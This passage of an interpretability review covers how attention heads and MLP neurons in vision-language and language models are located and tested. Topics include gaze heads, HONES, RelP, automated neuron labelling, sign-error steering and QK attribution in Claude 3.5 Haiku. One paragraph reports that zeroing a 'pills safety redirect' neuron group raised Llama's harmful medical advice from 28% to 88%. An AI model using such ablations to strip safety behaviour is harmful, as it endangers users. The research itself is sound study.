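*How VLMs Plan What's Next* suggests that the gaze score identifies heads involved in one step of a longer process. The published top 100 gaze heads include 23 of the 32 heads that this study found to read the relevant part of the image, but only seven of the 50 it found for other steps.

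### Does the model need these heads, or can they just steer it?

Kadir and Sonntag tested each set of 100 heads in two ways. To measure *necessity*, they stopped the heads from attending to the image and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer fell. They then subtracted the corresponding drop for an unrelated image, which was close to zero. To measure *steering*, they showed four photos in a grid and forced the heads to attend either to the photo with the correct answer or to a wrong one. The steering score is the difference in the correct answer's probability between the two cases.

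The table shows the results for heads selected on photographs. The last column is an average over 20 sets of random heads from the same layers.

| Question asks for | Attention measured from | Necessity | Steering | Steering, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A position | Last token | −0.002 | 0.159 | 0.092 |
| A position | Question | 0.036 | 0.169 | −0.056 |
| An object | Last token | −0.002 | −0.132 | 0.257 |
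| An object | Question | 0.126 | 0.148 | 0.147 |

The first row uses the gaze score's settings, and the model evidently doesn't need those heads for this test. The heads in the last row matter more than any of 250 random sets from the same layers, but they are far from indispensable, since the correct answer's probability only fell from about 0.995 to 0.883. Attending strongly to images isn't enough to make a head necessary, as the 100 heads with the most image attention scored −0.002.

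Blocking the heads in the last row only at the question and answer options had the full effect, while blocking them only at the last token had none. Presumably, the question tokens already contain the visual information by the time the last token attends to them.

In the steering tests, single random sets of heads from the same layers scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, so a selected set that scores 0.15 can look much better or much worse than random depending on which set serves as the control. Both earlier studies compared their heads with only one random set. Compared with 20 random sets per setting, none of the 12 selected sets steered significantly better. When Kadir and Sonntag also matched the random heads by how much they attend to images, four selected sets scored higher than all 20 controls, though the scores of these controls varied just as widely. The necessity results held with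 both kinds of control.

This doesn't show that random heads could match the 83.1% on comics, because Kadir and Sonntag used a different steering task. Their null result may also depend on the strength of the intervention. They added 10,000 to the attention scores for one photo and subtracted 10,000 from the others, which leaves the other photos with no weight. In a small pilot they used 3 instead, which still multiplies the chosen photo's relative weight by e⁶, or about 400. The two sets of heads selected with object questions and attention from the question then scored 0.87 and 0.79, each higher than all five random sets it was compared with. Five random sets are too few to be sure, but gentler steering may depend on choosing the right heads.

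The link between necessity and the choice of Q doesn't hold in every model either. In Qwen3.5-9B, heads selected by attention from the last token were about as necessary as the others.

### From heads to the neurons they feed

*From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) starts from attention heads to find the neurons important for four tasks: answering questions about images, reading text in them, writing captions, and matching images to captions. Its method, HONES, first replaces each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measures how much the model's performance on the task drops. It keeps the heads that cause the largest drops, 30 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 25 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

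HONES then calculates each MLP neuron's direct contribution c_i to the correct answer at the last token, and repeats the calculation with one of the important heads replaced. The neuron's score is

I_i = Σ_h w_h · mean of max(c_i − c_i^(h), 0)

where c_i^(h) is the contribution with head h replaced, and w_h is the head's share of the total importance. Suppose a neuron contributes 0.5 normally, 0.2 without head A and 0.6 without head B, and the heads have weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Its score is 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.225. A neuron that contributes 0.5 whatever the heads do scores zero, even though its direct contribution in the intact model is the same.

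Wang and colleagues compared HONES with methods that search for neurons directly by masking the top 1% of neurons from each method and measuring the relative loss of accuracy on questions about new images.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Direct contribution | 7.4% | 9.8% |
| Yu and Ananiadou's score | 16.5% | 19.4% |
| Patching groups of neurons | 18.0% | 20.1% |
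| Best gradient method tested | 20.8% | 24.5% |
| HONES with random heads | 9.7% | 13.0% |
| HONES | 27.3% | 36.5% |

The gain seems to come from choosing the right heads, since HONES did much worse with random ones. Masking the neurons it selected lowered performance across all four tasks by an average of 18.4% in LLaVA and 21.9% in Qwen, compared with 5.3% and 8.2% for a version that ignored the heads. HONES was also faster than patching, taking 8.3 seconds per example in LLaVA, while patching took 82.4.

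However, it can't find neurons that act before the selected heads, because replacing a head doesn't affect earlier layers. It would miss the early neurons that, as Yu and Ananiadou found, activate later attention. It also scores neurons only at the last token, so it could overlook those that act mainly on the image or the question.

The neurons it finds for a task also depend on what the images contain. Of the groups of neurons that LLaVA shared between tasks, the group that ranked highly for captioning, question answering and reading text mattered most for captions, and masking it lowered caption quality by 14.3%. When Wang and colleagues covered the writing in the images, the loss fell to 4.4%, and neurons shared only by captioning and question answering became more important.

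## Grammar, capitals and sign errors: behaviours traced to MLP neurons

HONES needed a list of important heads to find the right neurons, but for some language behaviours researchers can find a small and nearly sufficient set of neurons without scoring any heads. The strongest evidence comes from Arora and colleagues' study of verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a January 2026 paper that later appeared at ICML.

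### Choosing between "is" and "are"

They used four existing sets of sentence pairs. The two sentences in each pair differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural, which changes the correct verb form.

| Sentence | Verb | Changed sentence | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
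| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

In the last two rows, another noun is closer to the verb than the subject is, so the model can't just make the verb agree with the most recent noun. For each set, Arora and colleagues scored the neurons on 300 pairs, kept the highest-scoring ones, and tested them on 40 other pairs. They counted the same neuron at two token positions as two units.

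The behaviour m is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. To measure faithfulness, they kept the selected neurons and set all the others to their averages:

faithfulness = [m(only selected neurons intact) − m(no neurons intact)] / [m(whole model intact) − m(no neurons intact)]

Completeness is calculated with the same formula, but after setting only the selected neurons to their averages. A perfect set scores 1 for faithfulness but 0 for completeness, because the other neurons should not be able to perform the task without it. Suppose m is 4 in the intact model and 1 with every neuron at its average. If m is 3.7 with only the selected neurons intact, faithfulness is 2.7/3 = 0.9. If m is 1.3 with only the selected neurons at their averages, completeness is 0.3/3 = 0.1.

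The attention heads keep working throughout these tests, just as the MLP blocks did when Wang and colleagues tested their 26 heads on the name task. A faithfulness of 1 therefore means that the selected neurons and the attention heads can together produce the behaviour without any other neurons. The tests don't establish whether the selected neurons could produce it without the heads.

### Why hidden neurons gave smaller sets

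Arora and colleagues first scored the units using integrated gradients with ten steps. Their sets of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than their sets of MLP output coordinates, even though each layer of this model has 14,336 hidden neurons and only 4,096 output coordinates. They attribute this difference to the nonlinearity that acts on each hidden neuron separately.

A single neuron's output direction generally has a nonzero entry in nearly all of the 4,096 coordinates. Keeping that neuron's whole contribution therefore requires only one unit if we select hidden neurons, but may require thousands if we select coordinates.

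The distribution of the scores fits this explanation. Hidden neurons' scores varied more and included more extreme values, so the top few neurons accounted for more of the total effect. The top neurons were also spread fairly evenly across the layers, whereas the top output coordinates were concentrated in the last two. The roughly 100-fold difference also appeared in Gemma 2 2B.

Earlier comparisons had used output coordinates as the "neurons", which made sparse autoencoder (SAE) features look much better. Using hidden neurons instead removed most of that advantage, and a better scoring method removed the rest. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model itself, whereas an SAE only approximates the activations and leaves an error that has no interpretation.

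The comparison also included attention outputs, whose scores were "haphazardly distributed", with unusually high values in a few layers. When Arora and colleagues scored each sentence without its partner, they needed considerably smaller sets of hidden neurons than of the alternatives, which included attention outputs. A fair comparison of neurons with heads would score whole heads, but the attention units here were coordinates of the summed output of all the heads in a layer, which are as arbitrary as the coordinates of an MLP block's output.

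### RelP

The better scoring method is relevance patching (RelP). Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) derived it in *RelP* from an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its input. Arora and colleagues developed the same method concurrently and applied it to single neurons. Like attribution patching, RelP multiplies the change in an activation by a gradient, but it takes the gradient from a simplified copy of the model that treats three quantities as constants: the scale in each normalization, the attention weights, and part of the MLP's nonlinearity. All three keep the values they had on the original sentence, so the copy gives the same output as the model and only the backward pass differs.

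RelP can help because of how it handles the nonlinearity. In Llama, each neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with two directions, passes one result, z, through the function z · σ(z), where σ(z) lies between 0 and 1, and multiplies this by the other result. At z = −1.28, the function equals −0.28 but its slope is zero, so an ordinary gradient would give z a score of zero. RelP treats σ(z) as a constant 0.22, which makes the slope 0.22 and the score relative to zero −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, the function's value.

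With σ(z) fixed, the neuron is still a product of two quantities that depend on the same input, so RelP halves the gradient through that product, as GIM does. With a zero baseline, the scores for each layer's residual stream then sum to the output. RelP needs one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients used ten in these experiments.

With RelP, about 200 of the model's 458,752 hidden neurons (less than 0.05%) gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement tests. The connections between neurons were less sparse. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

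Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts from the name task. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores had a correlation of 0.956 with activation patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. A few large effects can dominate a correlation, so a high value doesn't guarantee that every component's score is accurate. RelP may also have little advantage over attribution patching for coarse components. On a benchmark that scores heads and whole MLP blocks in Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues report an average error of 0.08 for both methods and 0.74 for a random ranking.

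The selected neurons make sense for the task. In sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at "secretaries" and "near" were mostly in the middle layers and concerned the number of the noun. One of them responds to plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", where the model predicts the verb, the important neurons were mostly in late layers and concerned the verb's number. The neurons thus show the number information before and after it moves to "cars", and attention heads must move it there.

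### From Dallas to Austin

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model could first work out that the state is Texas and then recall Texas's capital. Neither the question nor the answer mentions Texas, so the middle step would have to happen inside the network. Researchers had already found signs of this step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using learned features instead of neurons.

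Arora and colleagues looked for it in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, with 50 questions of this kind. They scored neurons by their contribution to the sum of the five highest logits and kept those that supplied at least 0.5% of it. For the Dallas question this left 257 neurons. They then picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Layers |
|---|---|---|
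| Capital | 6 | 3–20 |
| State | 6 | 0–21 |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17–23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 |

The two "Texas" neurons represent the middle step. To test each group, the researchers multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states instead of the right one. Scaling the activations changed the top answer for every group except "State", and the changes fitted the groups' names.

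A single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 also had a large effect across the dataset. Arora and colleagues could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions by scaling this neuron between 0 and 2. This is unusually strong evidence for one neuron, because it had the same effect on many different facts.

The six groups are weaker evidence. They closely match the earlier study of Claude, but the researchers knew that study and chose 23 of the 257 neurons by hand. They also removed 12 neurons that appeared for every dataset and at many positions. Chen and colleagues had similar trouble with components that contribute to every text.

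Neurons also have specific roles in arithmetic. Arora and colleagues studied 10,000 additions of numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit, they found at least one neuron whose score clearly separated sums ending in that digit from the rest. One neuron's score was high almost only when the sum ended in 7. Its automatically generated description was about years ending in 7 in texts about US presidents. That description probably fits the texts that activate the neuron most, but it would be a poor guide to its role in addition.

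### Describing the neurons automatically

A list of 257 neurons is too long for most people to interpret. In April 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the grouping and labelling. For each neuron, their program calculates how much each input word contributes to its activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely answer. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, using the harmonic mean of the two cosine similarities:

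similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the similarity of the two neurons' inputs and b is the similarity of their effects on the output. Negative values are set to zero. Two neurons might respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions, with a = 0.9 and b = −0.5. Their overall similarity is then 0, whereas a simple average would be 0.2. This matters for steering because opposing neurons in the same group would partly cancel each other's effects.

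One language model then writes descriptions of each group, and another tries to predict the group's scores from each description. The program keeps the description that gives the best predictions. For the hand-made groups in the Dallas example, these descriptions did about as well as an expert's on inputs (an average correlation of 0.77 against 0.78) and better on outputs (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison favours the program, since it could choose the best of 20 attempts using the same measure as the comparison.

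On the capitals questions, the program sorted the neurons into 64 groups. Arora and colleagues set one group at a time to zero:

| Group removed | Correct answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Austin | "Austin" 96.5% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin | "Austin" 52.7%, "Oklahoma" 22.1% |
| "Capital city first token" | Austin | "Texas" 93.4% |
| "Los Angeles California" | Sacramento | "Sacramento" 89.1% |
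| "Capital city first token" | Sacramento | "California" 87.1% |

The group of neurons that turns a state into its capital works the same way in both questions, but the middle step is less consistent. Removing the "Dallas Texas" neurons nearly halves the probability of "Austin", but removing the corresponding group for California leaves "Sacramento" far ahead. The model may handle that step in more places, or the grouping may have missed some neurons, so the Dallas example shouldn't stand for all questions of this type.

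The same program found neurons that affect a safety behaviour. In one prompt, a hurried user has five pills left over and can't remember which to take next. Llama gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers. Setting a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" to zero raised this to 88%, though it also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. The experiment had no random groups for comparison, but doubling the same neurons' activations had the opposite effect, lowering the harmful share to 20%.

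### One wrong sign

In long calculations, a model sometimes writes one wrong sign and does everything else correctly. Qwen 2.5 72B answered 323 instead of 83 for a determinant because it wrote a minus where a plus belonged. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (November 2026), Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar looked for the components responsible for such errors. They collected 3,253 correct and incorrect solutions from five models to problems on 4×4 determinants and integration by parts.

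They replayed each solution up to the sign in question and measured the sign's *lead*, which is the logit of the sign the model wrote minus that of the other sign. Using the logit lens, they found that the lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers for 70–100% of the errors, depending on the model and task. A few late MLP blocks typically made the largest direct contributions. Some of these blocks push towards a minus regardless of which sign the model is about to write, and others strengthen whichever sign is already ahead. The study scores whole MLP blocks, so it doesn't show whether a small set of neurons accounts for the sign.

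No tested head carried the sign alone. In Qwen, the head with the largest direct contribution on determinants added 0.36 to the wrong sign's lead. Removing that head lowered the lead by 0.17 and corrected none of 147 errors. Removing the component along the sign direction from five MLP blocks together lowered the lead by 2.52, so the head had less than 7% of that effect. However, this compares one head with five blocks. Removing the component from the most effective single block lowered the lead by only 0.46, less than three times the head's effect. Zeroing every head in the same layer also corrected no errors, which is better evidence against a role for attention.

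A head's direct contribution can be a poor guide to the effect of removing it. One head in Phi-4 added 2.89 to the wrong sign's lead on determinants and 3.99 on integrals, more than any MLP block, but removing it lowered the lead by only 0.46 and 0.23. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the experiment, the effect vanished. In Gemma 3 27B, some late heads had almost no direct contribution on integrals, but removing them together lowered the lead by 1.64 in the first batch of problems and 0.80 in the second, apparently because they act through later MLP blocks.

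The Gemma result also weakens the general conclusion about heads. Agarwal and colleagues tested only 5 to 12 heads for each model and task, chose them by direct contribution, and removed them only at the position where the model writes the sign. They could easily have missed a head that brings the relevant information to an earlier position, or one that acts only through MLP blocks.

### Does finding the place make it possible to steer?

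The study's title claim comes from a second experiment. Agarwal and colleagues took the difference between the unembedding vectors of minus and plus, adjusted it for the final normalization and scaled it to unit length. They then removed this direction d from the output h of late MLP blocks, two in each model:

h′ = h − α (h · d) d

Setting α = 1 removes the output's component along d, while α = 3 reverses the component and doubles its original size. The table gives the results at α = 3 for new problems where the model had wrongly written a minus.

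| | Determinants: errors decided late | Determinants: signs flipped | Integrals: errors decided late | Integrals: signs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 72% | 41% | 70% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80% | 24% | 100% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 35% | 97% | 93% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 95% | 34% | 95% | 70% |
| Phi-4 14B | 97% | 4% | 100% | 4% |

A random direction of the same size flipped one case in 923, so the effects are specific to the sign direction. But the share of errors decided late doesn't predict how many signs the intervention flips. Phi-4 has the highest share and is the hardest to steer. Agarwal and colleagues had predicted this before they scored the new problems.

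They attribute this to redundancy and the size of the lead. About 15 late layers in Phi-4 push towards the chosen sign, and that sign's median lead on determinant errors is 17.8 logits. They took the 15 MLP blocks with the largest direct contributions and replaced their outputs with averages, which reduced the lead by only 1.34 logits.

This means "localization" overstates the Phi-4 result. The decision appears late, but no small group of components accounts for it, and removing the sign direction from random sets of five blocks lowered the lead on determinants more than removing it from the selected five. If localization means finding a few necessary components, Phi-4 is the worst localized of the five models, and its resistance to steering is much less surprising. The result is still a useful warning for anyone who relies on the logit lens to decide where to intervene.

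Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that blocks with a fixed push towards minus are easier to steer than blocks that strengthen the current choice. Their results don't fit this well, since Llama, which has the strengthening kind, flips more often than Qwen, which has the fixed push.

The intervention that flips wrong signs can also break correct ones. In Llama, it broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs in determinants but none of 72 correct plus signs. The direction represents the minus sign rather than whether a sign is wrong, so anyone using it to correct errors would need to know in advance which signs were wrong.

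### When are neurons enough?

About 200 neurons can account for subject-verb agreement because the output is a choice between two verb forms and grammatical number is common enough to have its own neurons. Rarer concepts may not have their own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons with *transcoders*, auxiliary networks that imitate an MLP block using many rarely active features. For 1,500 specific word pairs, the text that most activated the best transcoder feature contained the right pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons.

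For more common concepts, transcoder features and single neurons are often the same. In the late layers of many models, about half of the active transcoder features closely matched a single neuron. After Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a small linear correction, keeping only the most active neurons preserved a model's predictions better than a transcoder did. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations but harder at moderate ones, where a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Neurons are therefore a good choice for common concepts in the later layers, especially when the neurons are strongly active, but a poor choice for specific phrases or for the early layers.

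These neurons still depend on attention heads for their input. In the ADAG study, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers of Llama. Neurons in later layers rely on text further back, which only attention can bring to them.

RelP holds attention weights fixed, so it credits a neuron for information that a head carries from it to a later position, but not for changing where the head attends. In "The secretaries near the cars", a neuron could mark "secretaries" as the subject and so make a later head attend to that word instead of "cars", and RelP would miss this effect.

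Assuming fixed attention weights is reasonable for agreement, because the two sentences in a pair have the same structure and the heads probably read the same positions in both. The faithfulness test uses the original model, in which attention weights can change. But if the averages come from sentences with the same structure, as seems likely, they preserve which word is the subject, and the heads can still find it. Setting the other neurons to zero would remove that information. Arora and colleagues report that hidden neurons still gave the smallest sets when the others were set to zero, though this doesn't show how much the fixed weights left out.

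On the name task the assumption would fail, since the S-inhibition heads matter mainly because they change where the name movers read.

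## Why a head reads where it does: Claude 3.5 Haiku

Like RelP, Anthropic's *attribution graphs*, which researchers used to find the "Texas" step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, hold attention weights fixed. This often does little harm, but when an answer depends on where the heads read, the graph leaves out the main step. Anthropic's researchers have since found ways to explain part of that step, and their results raise doubts about whether a single head is the right unit to score.

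### What an attribution graph leaves out

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLP neurons with features learned by a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the outputs of the MLP blocks at that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which roughly a hundred are active at any one token.

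The learned features reconstruct the MLP outputs only approximately. In an 18-layer test model, swapping them in left the most likely next token unchanged for about half of the prompts in a set that excluded those very easy for the model. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the missing part of each MLP output back in as an "error node". This makes the output exact, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.

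They also freeze the attention patterns and the scale of each normalization at their values for that prompt. The effect of one active feature on another is then a simple product,

edge = (activation of the source feature) × (weight from source to target)

and the edges into a feature add up to its input. Edges can still run from one token to another, because the heads' OV circuits still carry information. The graph contains nothing about the QK circuits.

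After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph for this prompt has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the first "Sally" to the "Sally" logit at the end. This edge correctly shows that the model copied the word, but it doesn't explain why the heads attended to "Sally" instead of "visiting" or "sad". Earlier researchers had already used induction heads to explain this in small models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method is in a sense a step backward here. They call the graphs "essentially useless" for many such prompts.

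Frozen attention can also make a word look irrelevant. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but "National" has minimal influence on the answer in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word affects the answer mainly by changing where the heads attend.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

A head's attention score, before the softmax, is the dot product of a query and a key. If x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two positions, the score is

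s = (W_Q x_q) · (W_K x_k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

where W_QK stands for W_Qᵀ W_K. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use sparse autoencoders to write both streams as sums of features. Suppose feature i has activation f_i at the query position, feature j has activation g_j at the key position, and d_i and d_j are their directions. Multiplying out the two sums gives

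s = Σ_i Σ_j f_i g_j (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j) + terms for the bias and the reconstruction error

This is *QK attribution*. Each term belongs to a pair of features, one at the position that reads and one at a position the head might read from. Other researchers had used the same expansion, including on the name task, but Kamath and colleagues connected it to attribution graphs.

In one of their examples, two kinds of feature pair matter at once. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", Haiku predicts "Sue". The table uses real features but invented numbers to show how the score between the second "Mary" and "Sue" might break down. The rows are features at "Mary", the columns are features at "Sue", and the last factor in each product is the interaction strength d_iᵀ W_QK d_j.

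| | "Token after Mary", activation 3 | "Name of an aunt or uncle", activation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary", activation 2 | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 2 × 0 = 0 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle", activation 1 | 1 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |

The total score is 5. Removing "name of an aunt or uncle" from the key side would lower it to 3, which would still favor attention to "Sue".

If a head compared a single property of the query with a single property of the key, the table couldn't have both nonzero entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues conclude that this comparison has a rank of at least 2, meaning that it involves at least two independent matches. They call even that a dramatic oversimplification, since other pairs also contribute. For example, the query's bias, which is the same for every text, interacts with general name features, so these heads tend to attend to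 names regardless of the current word.

### Which heads carried the information

Haiku has many heads, and a QK attribution is only useful for the ones that moved the information in question. Kamath and colleagues find these by dividing each edge among the heads. For a source feature s at one token and a target feature t at another, the share of head h, its *head loading*, is

loading(h) = a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_O W_V v_s) · A_h

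where a_s and a_t are the two activations, v_s and v_t are the features' directions, and A_h is the head's attention from the target's position to the source's. The part in brackets measures how well the OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. If two heads are equally good at turning "Sally" into "say Sally", but one gives "Sally" 0.9 of its attention and the other 0.1, the first has nine times the loading.

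The formula works only if the information passes through a single layer of heads. Suppose a model has 16 heads per layer and two features are five layers apart. In each layer, the signal can pass through any of the 16 heads or skip them all, which gives 17⁵ routes, or about 1.4 million, before counting the tokens it could pass through. Each edge in the original graphs is the sum of all such routes.

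To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge then has one term for each head in a single layer, one for the MLP block, and one for the part of the stream that passes straight through. They had also tried learning features for the attention layers, but reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. One drawback of their solution is that the effect of one feature on another through an MLP block is no longer a fixed weight, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt under study.

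For "Aunt Sally", a small set of heads carries the edges from the first "Sally" to the end of the prompt. Their scores combine a general match for names with a more specific match for the names of aunts and uncles. An earlier set of heads moves the information that "Aunt" came before "Sally". These heads have high scores when the query position holds a first name and the key position holds a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." A simple pair of induction heads follows the same sequence, but here both steps match on meaning instead of exact tokens.

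Kamath and colleagues tested this by changing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only where the selected heads' QK circuits read them, which left the information available for copying unchanged. When they removed these features, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the features affect where the heads read, not just what they copy.

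The researchers had to change 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect. They suspect self-repair, in which heads in later layers start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they had to change fewer than half as many.

### How Haiku picks an option

In another prompt, Haiku has to answer "In what year did World War II end?" with (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. It answers "B", and the original attribution graph again shows little more than that letter being copied. Ameisen and colleagues had found three features that are active on the correct option and had guessed that heads use them to choose where to read, but they couldn't confirm this from the graphs.

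QK attributions support the guess. In the heads that carry the answer, "correct answer" features on the key side interact with both the query's bias and a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. Because of the bias, these heads always tend to attend to correct answers, and the query feature strengthens this tendency when the model has to choose an option.

Kamath and colleagues then weakened the key-side "correct answer" features on option B, either alone or while adding them to A or to C. The model's answer changed with the features, and the researchers consider the mechanism validated.

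QK attribution explains how Haiku finds the option it has marked as correct, but not how it determines that 1945 is correct. The "correct answer" features seem to depend on features for the end of the war, both at "1945" and in the question, but error nodes hide the connections between those tokens.

The mechanism may also depend on the model or on the layout of the question. A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, tested Llama 3 models on prompts with the question first and prompts with the options first. When the options come first, the model hasn't seen the question as it reads them, so it can't mark one as correct then and would need some other way to choose. The post's conclusion is less certain than its title suggests, because it relies on a list of heads with large direct effects. Its author acknowledges that a circuit using "correct answer" features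 could work indirectly, or through the same heads, without showing up in this analysis.

### Opposites and yellow bananas

Haiku completes the French sentence *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". The original graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large", and researchers had suspected that certain heads turn a word into its opposite. *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* found such heads in other models of various sizes and architectures by analyzing their OV circuits, which turned "hot" into "cold" and "north" into "south".

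An OV circuit can't explain why the head is active in this sentence and not whenever "petit" appears. Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of heads carries the edges from "small" to "large", and that these heads' attention depends on "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. Inhibiting the "opposite" features made "large" much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" itself or synonyms such as "faible". Inhibiting the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect. The heads seem to supply the step from a word to its opposite, because the model stays close to the original meaning when that step is disrupted.

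Head loadings mattered even more for a question about bananas. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". The researchers expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. In both cases, the features behind the answer receive strong input from fairly similar features at "banana", so the source features don't explain why the answers differ.

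One set of heads, the *concordance heads*, attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another set, the *discordance heads*, does so when they don't. Pairing "yellow" with "banana" raises the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, while pairing "red" with "banana" does the reverse. The OV circuits of the two sets then write different signals, which lead to "Yes" or "No".

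When Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads, attention shifted from one set to the other and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of even one such head could flip the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" took a stronger intervention than the reverse, possibly because failing any one of several checks is enough to make a statement false.

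The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", apparently by using a feature for numbers that are 5 apart. Calling them "colour heads" would therefore have been wrong, and "concordance heads" may also be too narrow or too broad. Kamath and colleagues say more work is needed to find out which properties these heads can check.

### What QK attribution still misses

QK attribution explains an attention score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores at all the other positions. In the "Aunt Mary Sue" example, "Sue" has a score of 5. If the head can read only one other token, "Sue" gets 99% of the attention when that token's score is 0, 50% when it is 5, and 5% when it is 8. QK attribution gives the same breakdown of the score for "Sue" in all three cases.

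A full explanation would therefore have to include why the head doesn't attend elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores for every position, including the contributions of feature pairs that lower attention, but they have to find the ones that matter by hand.

Their analysis also leaves out word order. If the text mentioned several people with titles before their names, a head that links a name to its title should prefer the nearest one. Many models represent position by changing the query and key calculation based on the distance between tokens, so residual stream features alone can't account for that preference. The formula can be adapted, but the researchers leave the role of position in these examples to future work.

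They also warn that they name each head for what it does on the prompt under study and don't expect it to do only that on other text.

### Is a head one thing?

Luger and colleagues tested that warning with HeadVis, which shows a head's attention patterns on many ordinary texts and calculates QK and OV attributions for any pair of tokens. Anthropic's researchers already knew one of their heads, which handles years, split words and line breaks, from a study of how Haiku tracks line width. Researchers studying dates could just as easily have called it a "year head".

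To check that these are separate jobs, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs with the largest outputs, then plotted each set along the few directions in which it varied most. The three jobs formed separate clusters in each set. This is fairly strong evidence, but a more direct test would be to replace the head with three simpler ones and check that together they reproduce its output.

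Even the description "handles years" was inexact. When the researchers tried every year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The individual QK attributions had not indicated this limit. They showed that the head matches pairs such as "1" and "776", which suggests a rule for all years from 1000 to 1999.

A neuron with three unrelated jobs would write in the same direction for all of them, so later components would need other neurons to tell the jobs apart. A head can write the output of each job in a different direction, which lets a later component read only the one it needs. However, a single attribution score for the head adds the contributions of all its jobs together, and removing the head disrupts all of them.

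One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku picks the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activate it most are multiple-choice questions, which are rare in ordinary text. In those texts, the head helps the model repeat something from earlier, such as the label in a sentiment classification task or the name of a speaker in a dialogue. Its QK circuit makes it attend to content that the model has marked as relevant when there is a sign that the model is about to produce such content. Its OV circuit always copies what is at the attended token.

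The answer-selection head could still be doing several jobs that share a pattern, because different features are active in each case. Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up nearby. The closest ones also marked relevant content of various kinds, even though their directions in the residual stream were nearly perpendicular. When they did the same with a year feature in the other head, all the closest features were about years. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one broad job, but they examined only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test.

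### The foreign city

A third head mostly attends between places, people and teams. Luger and colleagues noticed that it attended from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, although only Modrić had played for Real Madrid. They then generated 185 sentences that each list five cities and say they "are all cities in" a certain country, when one of them is not. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the other four. A head with no preference would do this about 20% of the time.

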